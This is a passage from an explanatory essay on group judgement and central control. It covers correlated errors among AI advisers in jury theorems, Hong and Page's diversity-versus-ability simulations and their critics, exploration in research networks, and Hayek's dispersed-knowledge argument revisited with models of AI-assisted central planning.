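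Independence of this kind is a strict requirement. If two societies are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, they will be wrong together in only 1% of cases. If that share rose above about 4.4%, the majority of three would do worse than the adviser alone. Human judges often fall well short of independence. In the forecasting data that *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analyses, groups of three from the most accurate tenth of forecasters were all wrong on 2.95% of questions, compared with the 0.15% that would be expected if their errors were independent. After allowing for how hard each question was, forecasters with the same training shared no more errors than those with different training. But forecasters who could see one another's forecasts were wrong together 15% more often than people from different teams. Two societies could likewise teach the same methods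 and remain useful checks on each other, but not if both took their answers from one adviser.

Very few people are needed to match a superb adviser if they really are independent. About 950 voters who are each right 55% of the time equal an adviser who is right 99.9% of the time, and a million would do far better than the adviser. A common rule of thumb, set out in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), shows how quickly correlation erodes this. It counts n voters with correlation ρ as

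n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.01, the 950 voters count as about 91, and no electorate of any size counts as more than 100. The formula is only a guide, because the effect also depends on what causes the correlation. In the opinion-leader model, voters at 55% whose votes have a correlation of 0.008 are still just below the threshold, so a large enough group of them would be almost infallible.

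### Several advisers instead of one

Competition between advisers could restore some of the lost accuracy. In the earlier example of a million voters, the 20% who copy might divide equally between two advisers who are each right 95% of the time. If one adviser is wrong, the two groups of copiers cancel out and the remaining voters, who vote independently, decide the result. The electorate is then wrong only when both advisers are. If the advisers err independently, this happens in one case in 400, so accuracy rises from 95% to 99.75%, but it stays at 95% if they always make the same mistakes.

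AI advisers share many mistakes. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that nine AI models judging the same material supply only about as much information as two independent judges. Asking one model the same question many times also limits accuracy in the way shared evidence limits a crowd's. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct.

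A simple majority may not be the best rule for a panel of AI systems. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models committees that approve or reject cases, using votes from 28 language models on four tasks. Shared errors cap the committee's accuracy and can also change how many approvals it should require, especially if accepting a bad case does more harm than rejecting a good one.

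### Why good panels look divided

Even ideal advisers are more likely to disagree visibly as their number grows. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) compares the probability that the majority is right with the probability of "visible dissent", a split with at least two advisers on each side. It assumes that advisers are independent and that each is right with the same probability p. With 20 advisers at p = 0.9, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the user sees such a split 61% of the time.

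As the panel grows, the probabilities of a correct majority and of a split both approach 1, but at different speeds. With K advisers, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like (4p(1 − p))^(K/2), while the chance of near-unanimity shrinks roughly like p^K. The two rates are equal when 4p(1 − p) = p², which gives p = 0.8. At or above that accuracy, a correct majority is always more likely than a split. Below it, splits eventually become more likely than correct majorities. Splits first catch up at 32 advisers when p is 0.75, at 14 when p is 0.7 and at 6 when p is 0.6. A split panel can still have a correct majority, so the majority doesn't become unreliable just because splits are more likely.

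A narrow split is still a good reason to be less confident. With 14 independent advisers at p = 0.7, the majority is right 94% of the time on average, but only 84% of the time when the vote is eight to six. The second figure depends only on the margin, so a majority of 501 to 499 would also be right 84% of the time. Real users may not adjust to the margin this precisely. In an experiment reported in *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), people with three AI advisers usually became more accurate after seeing the advice, but those who saw a near-even split among five did not.

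To avoid confusing users, a company could merge the panel's verdicts into one recommendation. If the advisers are independent, the merged answer is excellent and copying it does little harm. If they share errors, merging gives all the voters a single opinion leader again. When users can see that the panel is split, those who copy an adviser vote on different sides, so their votes partly cancel and leave more of the decision to people using their own judgement.

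### When unanimity is a warning

Agreement is strong evidence only when advisers could easily have disagreed. If 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, they will all be wrong on about one question in twenty million. In simulations by Sasahara and colleagues, a modest correlation raises this rate to one in 2,000, and a stronger correlation raises it to one in 66. The user can't distinguish these failures from unanimous correct answers.

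A panel with a single dissenter can be more trustworthy than a unanimous one. Suppose ten advisers share a flaw that makes all of them wrong on 5% of questions, and on every other question each is independently right 90% of the time. When the panel is unanimous, it is right only 87% of the time, because the flaw also produces unanimous verdicts. A nine-to-one majority is almost certainly right, because the flaw would have made all ten advisers wrong together.

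Sasahara and colleagues propose testing for shared errors by measuring how often advisers disagree. Their 14 advisers should split on about 95% of questions if they are independent, but in the correlated simulations they split on only 82.5% or 63%. Too little disagreement therefore suggests shared errors, once the test allows for easy questions and advisers of unequal ability. The test cannot show whether the advisers are accurate, because advisers who are right 30% of the time split as often as those who are right 70% of the time.

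Correlated errors usually make a panel less accurate, but not always. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) proves that for three advisers under one standard model of shared error, majority accuracy falls steadily from Condorcet's value for independent advisers to that of a single adviser as correlation rises. Sasahara and colleagues give a counterexample outside that model. All three advisers are right half the time, exactly two are right 30% of the time, and none is right the remaining 20%. Each adviser is right 70% of the time and their errors are correlated, but the majority is right 80% of the time, slightly more than the 78.4% that independent advisers would achieve.

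### Voters who know when to abstain

A group can also protect itself by having its less reliable members abstain. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, proves a jury theorem for agents, human or artificial, who first estimate their own reliability by answering practice questions and finding out after each one whether they were right. Each agent then votes on the real question only if it is confident enough that its reliability is above one half. If the agents' average competence stays above one half and the confidence requirement isn't too strict, the majority's accuracy approaches 1 as the group grows.

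In Karge's simulations, half the agents are right 35% of the time and half 75% of the time, with 19 practice questions each. When the required confidence is 50%, about 99% of the stronger agents vote but only 9% of the weaker ones do, which raises the accuracy of the average vote from 55% to 72%. A very strict requirement backfires because even good agents can't build up enough evidence to meet it. The theorem also assumes independent judgements and feedback on past answers, so it gives no protection against a mistake that all the agents share on a new kind of question, or on political questions where nobody ever learns the right answer.

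Abstention would make an electorate much harder for an adviser to capture. Voters who are right 72% of the time can tolerate a copying rate of 30%, compared with 9% for voters who are right 55% of the time. But AI advice may discourage people from abstaining. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, although the advice was usually wrong. Participants became more confident and less accurate, and paying them for accuracy only partly corrected this. About 46% of the agents in Karge's simulation abstain. If they copied a shared adviser instead, only 39% of the votes would be correct whenever the adviser was wrong, so the adviser would decide every result.

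## Computer simulations of diverse groups and independent explorers

Jury theorems concern the choice between options already proposed. Many public problems have thousands of possible solutions, and the difficulty is finding a good one. In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published computer simulations of this kind of search, in which groups of randomly chosen problem solvers usually found better solutions than groups of the best individual solvers. They summed this up as "diversity trumps ability", using "diversity" to mean different methods of search.

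### A search around a ring

The model has 2,000 possible solutions arranged in a ring, each with a random value between 1 and 100. Each solver's rule is an ordered list of three different numbers from 1 to 12. There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 such rules, and one solver for each. A solver takes the first number in its rule and looks that many places ahead. If the value there is higher, it moves there, and otherwise it stays. It then does the same with the second and third numbers, returns to the first, and keeps cycling until none of the three leads to a higher value.

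In *Diversity and Democracy*, Holman, Berger and colleagues follow a solver with the rule (3, 8, 2) that starts at position 1987. The position three places ahead is worse, so the solver stays. Position 1995, eight places ahead, is better, so it moves there. The positions two, three and eight places ahead of 1995 are all worse, so the search ends at a value of 82. Even if position 1996 were worth 100, the solver would not find it, because its rule doesn't check one place ahead.

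A solver's ability is the average value it reaches when it starts once from each of the 2,000 positions. The nine solvers with the highest averages form one group, and nine solvers picked at random form the other. In each group, one member searches until it is stuck, the next continues from there, and they take turns until nobody can improve on the current position.

In *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,000 random rings. The random groups had a small but very consistent advantage. They averaged 94.82, compared with 92.53 for the groups of best performers, and scored higher in 97.6% of the runs.

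The best performers lose because they resemble one another. On one of Grim and colleagues' rings, all nine top rules contained the numbers 4 and 12, and the nine solvers had only five different jumps between them. When one of them got stuck, the others had little new to try. A random group has more jumps to choose from. A random rule has a three-quarters chance of lacking any given jump, so the chance that ten random solvers all lack it is (3/4)^10, or about 6%. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, found that nearly half of the random groups of ten had all twelve jumps.

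In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson disputes that diversity explains Hong and Page's result. She built groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, and they did worse than a typical random group. She suggested that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness. But Hong and Page's measure compares rules position by position, so it treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although both contain the same three jumps. Grim and colleagues instead built groups that repeated as few jumps as possible, and these beat random groups at every setting they report. A variety of jumps therefore does explain the result, and random selection is just an easy way to get that variety.

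### When expertise carries over

Elizabeth Anderson and other democratic theorists took the simulation as evidence that ordinary people can outperform experts. But an expert's skill should carry over to new problems of the same kind, and the best performers' skill in this model hardly does. Holman and colleagues split the ring in two and found that a solver's score on one half explained only 1% of the variation in scores on the other. The best performers had rules that happened to suit one set of random numbers. Holman and colleagues conclude that a diverse group typically does best on problems "where there are no real experts".

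Grim and colleagues also tried smoother rings, in which values rise and fall gradually. They put random values at points some distance apart and filled the gaps with slopes. The average distance between these points is the smoothing factor. Many real problems are somewhat smooth. For example, a slightly higher tax rate usually has slightly different effects. On smoother rings, a solver that does well on one ring tends to do well on another. The correlation between a solver's scores on two separate rings is 0.16 when the values are fully random and 0.96 at a smoothing factor of 2. The best rules are also easier to explain. Nearly all of them contain the number 1, which lets a solver climb a slope step by step, and many contain 12, which can take it across a valley.

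Once the smoothing factor exceeds 4, the groups of best performers do better than the diverse groups. Their lead is consistent but tiny, for example 0.760 against 0.756 on a scale from 0 to 1 at a factor of 6. So under Hong and Page's other settings, diverse groups win mostly on problems where there is hardly any ability to select for.

At a smoothing factor of 8, random groups outperform the experts again if the rules may contain numbers up to 24 or more. As a rough guide, Grim and colleagues found that random groups do better when the longest possible jump is at least three times the smoothing factor. The experts still concentrate on a few good jumps, but these are now a smaller share of those available. Increasing the group size also helps random groups relative to experts, because each extra expert mostly repeats what the others can already do.

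The way a group works together matters too. In a "tournament", all members search from the same position at once, then start again from the best position anyone found. This helps random groups, but mixed groups do better. With jumps of up to 12, groups of nine that included three or four experts did best, and every mixed group beat both nine experts and nine random solvers. In the relay version on smooth rings, the best groups had seven or eight experts and one or two random members. Someone designing a committee could reasonably conclude that it should include both experts and outsiders.

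Reijula and Kuorikoski tested the trade-off between diversity and ability on problems where particular skills matter. They added to the random ring a staircase of rising values that solvers can climb only with certain jumps, such as 5 and 12. Groups of the best performers did better when the groups were small and the staircase required few different jumps. Large random groups had a slight advantage when it required many. In another model, where each solution consisted of 20 yes-or-no choices, the two kinds of group did equally well when searches started from random points and the order of methods varied. Groups of the best did better when both were fixed. Reijula and Kuorikoski think that diversity probably helps real groups, but that Hong and Page's models can't show when it outweighs ability.

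### Solvers who complete each other's work

Hong and Page supported their simulation with a theorem. *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) illustrates the theorem with four possible solutions and three solvers. The table shows where each solver ends up from each starting point.

| Start | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
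| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

Solver 1 is the best individual, with an average result of 0.75 against 0.69 for each of the others. Starting from a, solver 1 gets to b and is stuck. Solver 2 can't improve a, but it can improve b to c. Solver 1 can then improve c to d, the best solution. Together these two reach d from every starting point.

The two weaker solvers can also beat the best one when they work together. From a, solver 3 gets to b and solver 2 gets from b to c, so the pair averages 0.81, although they never find d unless they start there. Romaniega is therefore wrong to write that no group without solver 1 can outperform it in this example, if performance means average value, as it does in his definition and in the theorem.

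The theorem assumes that no solver makes a solution worse, that every solver sometimes fails to find the best solution, that for every solution except the best, at least one solver can improve it, and that there is a single best solver. It also relies on conditions that Hong and Page did not state, including that no two solutions have the same value. Thompson showed that the theorem is false without this condition, because solvers can alternate forever between two equally good solutions.

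The proof works by making copies of the solvers. Thompson explains it with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Rolling the die 50 times produces a group that almost certainly includes all six solvers, who together can always find the best solution. Rolling it 10,000 times and picking the best 50 solvers produces 50 copies of the single best solver. The theorem assumes that 50 copies do no better than one and that the best solver sometimes fails, so the random group does better.

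Thompson and Romaniega both call the theorem trivial, because its conclusion does little more than restate its assumptions. In the conference draft *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, Landemore and Sakai (2024) reply that the premises of any theorem contain its conclusion, and that people can still find the conclusion surprising. This is a fair answer to the charge of triviality, but not to the objection that the theorem compares a group containing everyone with copies of one person. Hong and Page's own example was an organisation that hires 20 people out of 1,000 applicants. The 20 best applicants would be 20 different people, so the theorem doesn't show whether to hire them. Real people also divide up work. Thompson notes that ten copies of an algorithm would paint the same wall of a house ten times, which ten human painters are unlikely to do.

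### A solver that never gets stuck

Suppose a fourth solver joins Romaniega's three and reaches d from every starting point. This breaks the assumption that every solver sometimes fails, so the theorem no longer applies. The fourth solver averages 1 on its own. Solvers 1 and 2 together can equal that score, but no group can beat it, so adding other solvers to the fourth can't improve its result. Thompson points out that a program that checks all 2,000 positions and picks the highest is a perfect solver for Hong and Page's ring too.

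A solver can make the others redundant without being perfect. A solver on the ring whose rule contains all twelve jumps will often miss the highest value, but it stops only where every jump leads to a lower value, and the other solvers have no new jumps to try. The random groups did well because their members often had all twelve jumps between them, and a single solver with all twelve has the same advantage.

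But a solver can be far better than everyone else and still benefit from help. If the perfect solver in the example is replaced with one that gets from b to d, but from a only to c, where it gets stuck, the new solver averages 0.875, more than any of the original three. Solver 1 is weaker overall but can improve c to d, so the two together are perfect. The possible gain shrinks as the best solver improves, because nobody can add more than 0.01 to an average of 0.99. Whether people could still contribute to an AI adviser's search depends on whether it gets stuck in places where they would not, which can't be determined from its average score.

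Solver 1 doesn't need power to help. It only has to propose d, and a ruler would accept d because everyone in the model recognises a better solution when they see it.

### From diversity to numbers

The political theorist Hélène Landemore uses Hong and Page's work to argue for including everyone in political decisions. She holds that diversity matters more to a group's success than the average ability of its members. She adds that political problems are so uncertain that nobody can know in advance whose way of thinking they will require. She concludes that the easiest way to get enough diversity is "to include everyone in the group". Where that is impossible, she recommends a random sample of citizens.

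On the ring, adding more solvers stops helping much quite early. A group of ten random solvers lacks any given jump about 6% of the time, and a group of thirty lacks it about 0.02% of the time. Thirty people would therefore almost always have every method that a whole nation has. Returns also fall on average in Reijula and Kuorikoski's model of yes-or-no choices, where the chance that a new member adds more than the previous one did is 23% in groups of three and 12% in groups of eight. These results favour a randomly chosen citizens' assembly more than a mass electorate.

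Larger groups help if the decisive idea is rare. If one person in 10,000 has it, a group needs about 30,000 randomly chosen people for a 95% chance of including at least one who does. A country of 50 million would have about 5,000 such people, but letting everyone speak for one minute would take 95 years. Landemore claims that larger groups are smarter if all else is equal, but larger groups also need more time to hear everyone.

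Romaniega's main objection is that the argument takes ability for granted. In the theorem no solver ever makes things worse, so adding people can't do harm. Suppose instead that a new member always wants to move from c back to b. Solver 2 will keep moving the group from b to c, so the two can block each other indefinitely. Romaniega proves a theorem in which a group chosen for ability beats a more diverse group whose members can obstruct one another like this. He argues that Landemore's reasoning, once corrected, supports including everyone above some threshold of ability, a form of epistocracy. He doesn't endorse that conclusion on the basis of such models, which he considers uninformative about politics. Landemore answers that discussion filters out bad contributions, so including one more uninformed person can at most cause delay.

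### Citizens, experts and predictable problems

Landemore and Sakai accept that a single model can't support a general case for democracy, so they reviewed later research on it. They collected 2,662 records of works that cite Hong and Page's article or Page's book on the subject, and narrowed these to ten studies that repeated the simulation or analysed the theorem. Seven of the ten were simulations, and all seven found, like the original, that diverse groups do better on unpredictable problems, meaning rings with random values. As the problems became more predictable, the advantage shifted to experts or to mixed groups. Landemore and Sakai conclude that citizens should decide by default under deep uncertainty, and that experts should have more power where outcomes are easier to predict.

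This position is more careful than Landemore's original one, and the simulations mostly fit it. But the agreement among the studies is weaker evidence than it seems. Members of one research team wrote four of the eight simulation studies, counting the original, and used closely related code. Reijula and Kuorikoski wrote two more, one of which contains the model of yes-or-no choices, where diverse groups had no advantage.

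It is also hard to tell which real problems resemble a random ring. Landemore and Sakai suggest using an index of how often American newspapers mention a policy area together with uncertainty. By this measure, health care is the least predictable area, so it suits democratic decisions, while national security and monetary policy are among the most predictable and suit experts. They call the index a crude guide to predictability. Newspapers may write about uncertainty because a bill is stuck in Congress, even if specialists can predict its effects quite well.

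A different kind of model gives nearly the opposite pattern. The theorem assumes that every solver sometimes fails and that some solver can correct any wrong answer. These assumptions contradict each other in a choice between two options, because a solver who sometimes fails must be unable to correct the only wrong option. Duijf's *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems* (2026) therefore presents a new model for such choices. Each person consults five information sources of varying reliability and follows the majority. Experts are the people with the best set of sources, and because only a few sources are excellent, the experts mostly rely on the same ones.

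Two of Duijf's examples show the trade-off. In both, there are 18 sources, and each member of a three-person team consults three of them. The team pools its evidence and tosses a coin to settle ties. A team of experts consults only the four best sources. In the first example, those four are right 90% of the time and the rest 50%. The experts are right 97% of the time, while a diverse team that missed the good sources is right half the time. In the second example, the four best sources are right 60% of the time and the rest 59%. The experts are right 65% of the time, while a diverse team with nine separate sources is right 71% of the time.

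In Duijf's simulations with teams of nine, diverse teams did better than expert teams when the average source was right 70% or 75% of the time, but worse when it was right 55% or 60% of the time. Diversity therefore helped mainly when the problem was easy or the whole population was already well informed. Landemore and Sakai, however, would leave the hardest problems to diverse groups.

The two kinds of model differ in whether people can recognise a good contribution. On the ring, everybody sees immediately whether a proposed position is better, so one good suggestion is enough, even among a hundred useless ones. In Duijf's model, nobody can tell misleading evidence from sound evidence, so bad sources dilute good ones. Software testing is like the ring, because people can check whether a proposed fix works. Many political proposals are more like Duijf's model, since voters may wait decades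 to see the results of a pension reform and may never find out what would have happened without it.

### Explorers who share every result

Some problems can only be solved by trying things out, and then it matters who tries what. Suppose doctors know that an old treatment cures 50% of patients. A new treatment cures 60%, but nobody knows this yet. The doctors at one clinic start out 77% confident that the new treatment cures 60% of patients rather than 40%. They update this belief by Bayes' rule after every patient and always use whichever treatment looks better. It follows that they will give up the new treatment as soon as its failures outnumber its cures by three. The probability that this ever happens is

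(0.4 / 0.6)³ ≈ 0.30

Once they give up, they collect no more evidence about the new treatment, so they never discover their mistake.

Now suppose ten clinics share every result as it comes in. They have the same evidence and the same belief, so if one gives up, they all do at the same moment, and the probability of this is still 30%. If they look at the shared record only after every ten patients, the risk falls to roughly 14%. If the ten clinics keep separate records, about three of them give up on average, but the probability that all ten do is only about five in a million. The remaining clinics go on collecting evidence until there is no doubt, and when they publish it, the others can switch back.

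The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this effect in 2007 by simulating scientists who test whichever of two options looks better to them and see only the results of colleagues they are linked to. When all the scientists were linked to each other, the community agreed sooner but settled on the worse option more often than when each was linked to only two others. Zollman later gave the example of stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that the idea was right.

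David Lazer and Allan Friedman found a similar pattern in 2007 for problems with many possible solutions. Their simulated agents copy the most successful person they know, or try a small change if nobody they know is doing better. A densely connected group improves quickly, but soon everyone has copied the same decent solution and few alternatives remain. A sparsely connected group improves more slowly but ends up with a better solution. If a problem has only one peak, the best solution, both groups eventually reach it and the dense group gets there faster.

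Landemore and Sakai link these findings to their own through the idea of "transient diversity". A community needs to keep different approaches alive long enough to avoid dropping the best one, and then agree. Sparse networks, errors in communication, differences in how people work and stubbornness can all help maintain that diversity. But Zollman found that scientists who are stubborn and also rarely communicate may go on disagreeing long after the evidence should have settled the matter.

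Limited communication also helps in fewer cases than Zollman's first results suggested. In 2017, Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested his model under a wider range of conditions and found the benefit only on hard problems, where the two options are almost equally good, the community is small and each scientist collects little data at a time. On easier problems, well-connected communities were just as reliable, and faster. Similarly, the clinics with a shared record would wrongly abandon the new treatment less than 2% of the time if it cured 80% of patients, but 55% of the time if it cured 55%.

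Even if the doctors never spoke to each other, a shared AI adviser could undo the separation between clinics by reading all ten records and giving everyone the same advice. The clinics would then be acting on a single body of evidence again. We would need historical evidence to tell whether anything like this has narrowed actual research.

### One planner with many experiments

These models don't show that exploration needs many deciders. A single planner could order the clinics to give the new treatment to 500 patients, whatever the early results. The chance that the treatment would then cure fewer than half of them is only a few in a million. The planner would also see every result, so no clinic would be left using the worse treatment. Computer scientists have spent decades studying how best to schedule such trials, under the name "bandit problems" (after one-armed bandits, the slot machines).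 An AI planner could presumably apply their methods better than a loose community of doctors.

The clinics with a shared record fail because they always use the treatment that currently looks best. A planner will repeat this mistake on a larger scale unless they think further ahead. A planner who decides too early that an option is worthless also ends all work on it everywhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner wrongly drops 5% of the good options, while each of ten separate teams wrongly drops 30%. If the teams err independently, all ten will drop the same good option only about six times in a million, so together they lose far fewer good options than the planner, even though the planner is a much better judge than any one team. If the teams share the same training and adviser, all ten may drop the same good option far more often.

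The planner could get the same protection by giving ten teams their own budgets and promising not to interfere. Each team would then have a real decision right, because it could continue work the planner considers hopeless. But a planner with the power to break that promise might do so just when a project looks worst, which in the clinics' case is when independence matters most.

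## Economic theory of dispersed knowledge and central control

Friedrich Hayek recommended leaving economic decisions to the people who know the circumstances. A planner who gives ten research teams their own budgets is already doing some of this. Hayek was writing in the socialist calculation debate, a long dispute over whether a government could run an economy without markets. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises had argued that factories and machines would have no real market prices if nobody owned them privately, so planners could not compare one way of producing things with another. Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could set the prices themselves. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) describes his proposal, in which a planning board would revise a price whenever a surplus or shortage appeared.

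### Hayek's argument from knowledge

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that nobody has all the facts about resources, techniques and people's wants. These facts exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate people. He granted that anyone who had them all could find the best plan by pure logic.

Hayek was willing to leave scientific knowledge to a committee of well-chosen experts. He was concerned with knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which machine stands idle half the day or which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. These facts change constantly, and he thought economic problems arise only because things change. Statistics can't convey such facts to a central office, because statisticians have to lump together items whose differences in location and quality may matter for a particular decision.

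People with local knowledge also need to know how their choices fit into the wider economy, and they learn this from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises. Buyers then use less tin and makers of substitutes produce more, although hardly any of them know that the mine has closed.

Hayek concluded that society can use a person's special knowledge only if the decisions that depend on it "are left to him or are made with his active coöperation". Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, two economists who have revisited the argument in light of AI, quote the sentence without its last clause. The omission matters because active cooperation is more than answering a survey but less than having the right to decide.

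Hayek's argument and those that others have built on it give four reasons to doubt central control. A central authority may be unable to compute a good plan, receive tacit knowledge, or obtain knowledge that arises only when people choose and compete. It may also have no incentive to use what it knows.

### Computing a plan

Lange later believed that technology had removed the first obstacle. Martinelli's *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* quotes Lange's proposal to put the equations on an electronic computer and get the solution "in less than a second". According to Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network for the Soviet economy in 1962, but the authorities balked at the price, more than a trillion dollars in today's money. Chile's socialist government began a smaller project in 1971, and a coup ended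 it two years later. Neither project got far enough to show whether computers could plan an economy.

More intelligence helps most with this obstacle, and Hayek never based his argument on the obstacle alone. In a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), he conceded that an economy could produce more than a market does if someone could gather everyone's knowledge in one place and enter it into a computer. He thought it unfair to judge markets by a standard that no available method could reach. By the same reasoning, critics should compare an AI planner with real markets rather than with a perfect plan.

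### Receiving tacit knowledge

The philosopher Michael Polanyi described tacit knowledge by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". The Cosmos Institute essay gives the example of a bank manager who meets a business owner asking for more time to repay a loan. She senses that something is wrong but cannot list the cues in his posture and speech that prompted her suspicion.

Machines can learn some skills that nobody can put into words. Polanyi thought that no amount of theory could replace a driver's skill, yet self-driving cars now work well. Cosmos Institute replies that driving mostly involves seeing and moving, while the bank manager draws on years in her community and will suffer if she misjudges the case. It adds that somebody has to choose what to record for a machine to learn from, and might keep the transcript of a meeting but leave out the handshake. Cheaper recording reduces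 this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Intelligence alone doesn't remove this obstacle, because the planner also has to observe the facts. An AI system won't know that one corner of a field drains badly unless a sensor, a satellite image or the farmer reveals it. In one of Martinelli's examples, finding the best car for a woman named Sarah requires knowing that the local mechanic is her uncle and would give her a discount. A system that read everyone's messages could know this, but someone who judges by outcomes would have to count that surveillance against it.

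In a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, Daron Acemoglu takes Hayek's remark about statistics to imply that even an all-powerful language model couldn't handle dispersed knowledge. This inference is hasty, because Hayek's complaint was that statistics merge different items, and a modern database can keep a separate record of every sale. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) attributes to him the deeper claim that knowledge is dispersed by nature and often changes too fast for a centre to use. The point about speed is weaker than it was in 1945, since a central computer can now receive a shop's sales figures within seconds.

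### A model of who should own the cafés

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models the problems of computation and tacit knowledge mathematically. The model is about who should own the assets of a business, since the owner has the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open.

A hypothetical café chain has a headquarters and two local managers. All three first agree on who will own each café. Then each puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they produce and bargain over the proceeds. A manager who owns her café could carry on alone if the bargaining failed, so she can claim more of what her effort produces and has more reason to make that effort.

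Two numbers describe the trade-off:

- λ is the factor by which extra effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both cafés instead of one. It is at least 1, and it is high when the cafés' decisions depend heavily on each other.
- α measures local autonomy. It is the productivity of a manager's extra effort when she works alone in her own café, as a fraction of its productivity when she works with headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1.

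The bargaining follows a standard rule, the Shapley value, which pays each of the three parties the average of what it adds on joining the business, taken over all the orders in which they could join. In half of these orders, a manager joins before headquarters and adds only what she can produce alone. In a sixth, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining third, she joins last, and what she adds is the same whoever owns the cafés.

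Let v be what a little extra effort produces when a manager works with headquarters and her own café. If headquarters owns both cafés, the part of her reward that depends on ownership is λv/6, because without a café she produces nothing alone. If she owns her café, it is v/6 + αv/2. The first is larger when

λ > 1 + 3α

Central ownership never weakens headquarters' reason to invest, so it is better whenever this condition holds. It can still be better when the condition fails, if headquarters' own effort matters enough. When α is 0.5, the condition holds only if coordination makes effort more than two and a half times as productive.

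Hayek's case is the one in which the managers' knowledge can't be transferred. Each café is then useless without its own manager, so headquarters gains nothing by combining one manager's effort with the other's café. Central ownership only takes away the managers' fallback, so local ownership is better. If AI can turn the managers' knowledge into data, headquarters can own that knowledge along with the cafés, and the condition on λ applies again. Hayek wanted the people with the knowledge to make the decisions, but AI makes it possible to give a central decider that knowledge instead.

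Computing power enters when there are N cafés and headquarters can handle only K of them at a time. It gets the benefit of coordination only on those K, so central ownership is sure to be better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

The table shows how the threshold falls for ten cafés with α at 0.5.

| Cafés that headquarters can handle (K) | Value that λ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.1 |
| 2 | 8.1 |
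| 5 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.6 |

If headquarters can handle two of the ten cafés, coordination must make effort about eight times as productive to guarantee that central ownership is better. If it can handle all ten, a factor of 1.6 is enough. In a very large organisation the threshold is about 1.5 × N/K, so if coordination doubled productivity, headquarters would have to handle more than three quarters of the units to meet it. That is demanding for a whole economy. The formula also assumes that λ is the same whether headquarters coordinates two cafés or ten thousand, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call "quite strong".

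### Evidence from shops

The clearest evidence comes from retail. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies built a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder said that a shop manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". From 1987, Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite. Managers at headquarters could immediately see the sales of every product, and they then decided what each store would stock.

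Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter in 2017. The combined share of the four largest retailers rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Across the economy, firms that invested heavily in information technology grew larger, mostly in sales rather than staff.

Mrs. Fields and Walmart did use computers to take decisions away from local managers. The figures on market share are weaker evidence, since a large firm may still let its branches decide much for themselves, and mergers or cheap transport could also explain its growth. Most of the evidence also predates modern AI. In one early trial, Anthropic let a language model run a small shop, and the shop failed to make a profit. Even Walmart plans within a market, where it can see from rivals' prices when its plans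 are going wrong, while an authority that planned everything would have no rivals to learn from.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for several exceptions. People may keep an advantage in reading faces, in handling rare cases that leave little data, and in knowing their own unusual tastes. Laws may require a human decision, or people may want one, as when a judge passes sentence. Local control helps in turbulent times, when decisions must be quick. Even in an economy run entirely by AI, a rover on Mars has to act without waiting for signals from Earth. The machines also could not write contracts for everything that might happen, partly because more machines would create more possibilities to plan for. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. The exceptions based on distance or incomplete contracts favour many deciders, but those deciders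 could all be copies of one AI system.

### Knowledge that moves outwards

In his reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb argues that AI could instead favor decentralization. He points out that a franchise's local routines are often already in a manual, while headquarters holds the tacit skills in marketing and supply. AI could give those skills to the local owner. A single restaurant could then forecast demand and manage its stock as well as a chain does, and would have less need to join one. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it in an innovation challenge. He also doubts that a model of one firm can support sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism.

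Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that headquarters can pass its knowledge to local units, but argue that central control still works better where units depend heavily on each other. The disagreement is therefore partly about λ and α, which probably differ between industries. An airline has to coordinate flights across its network, while two hairdressers in different towns have little to coordinate.

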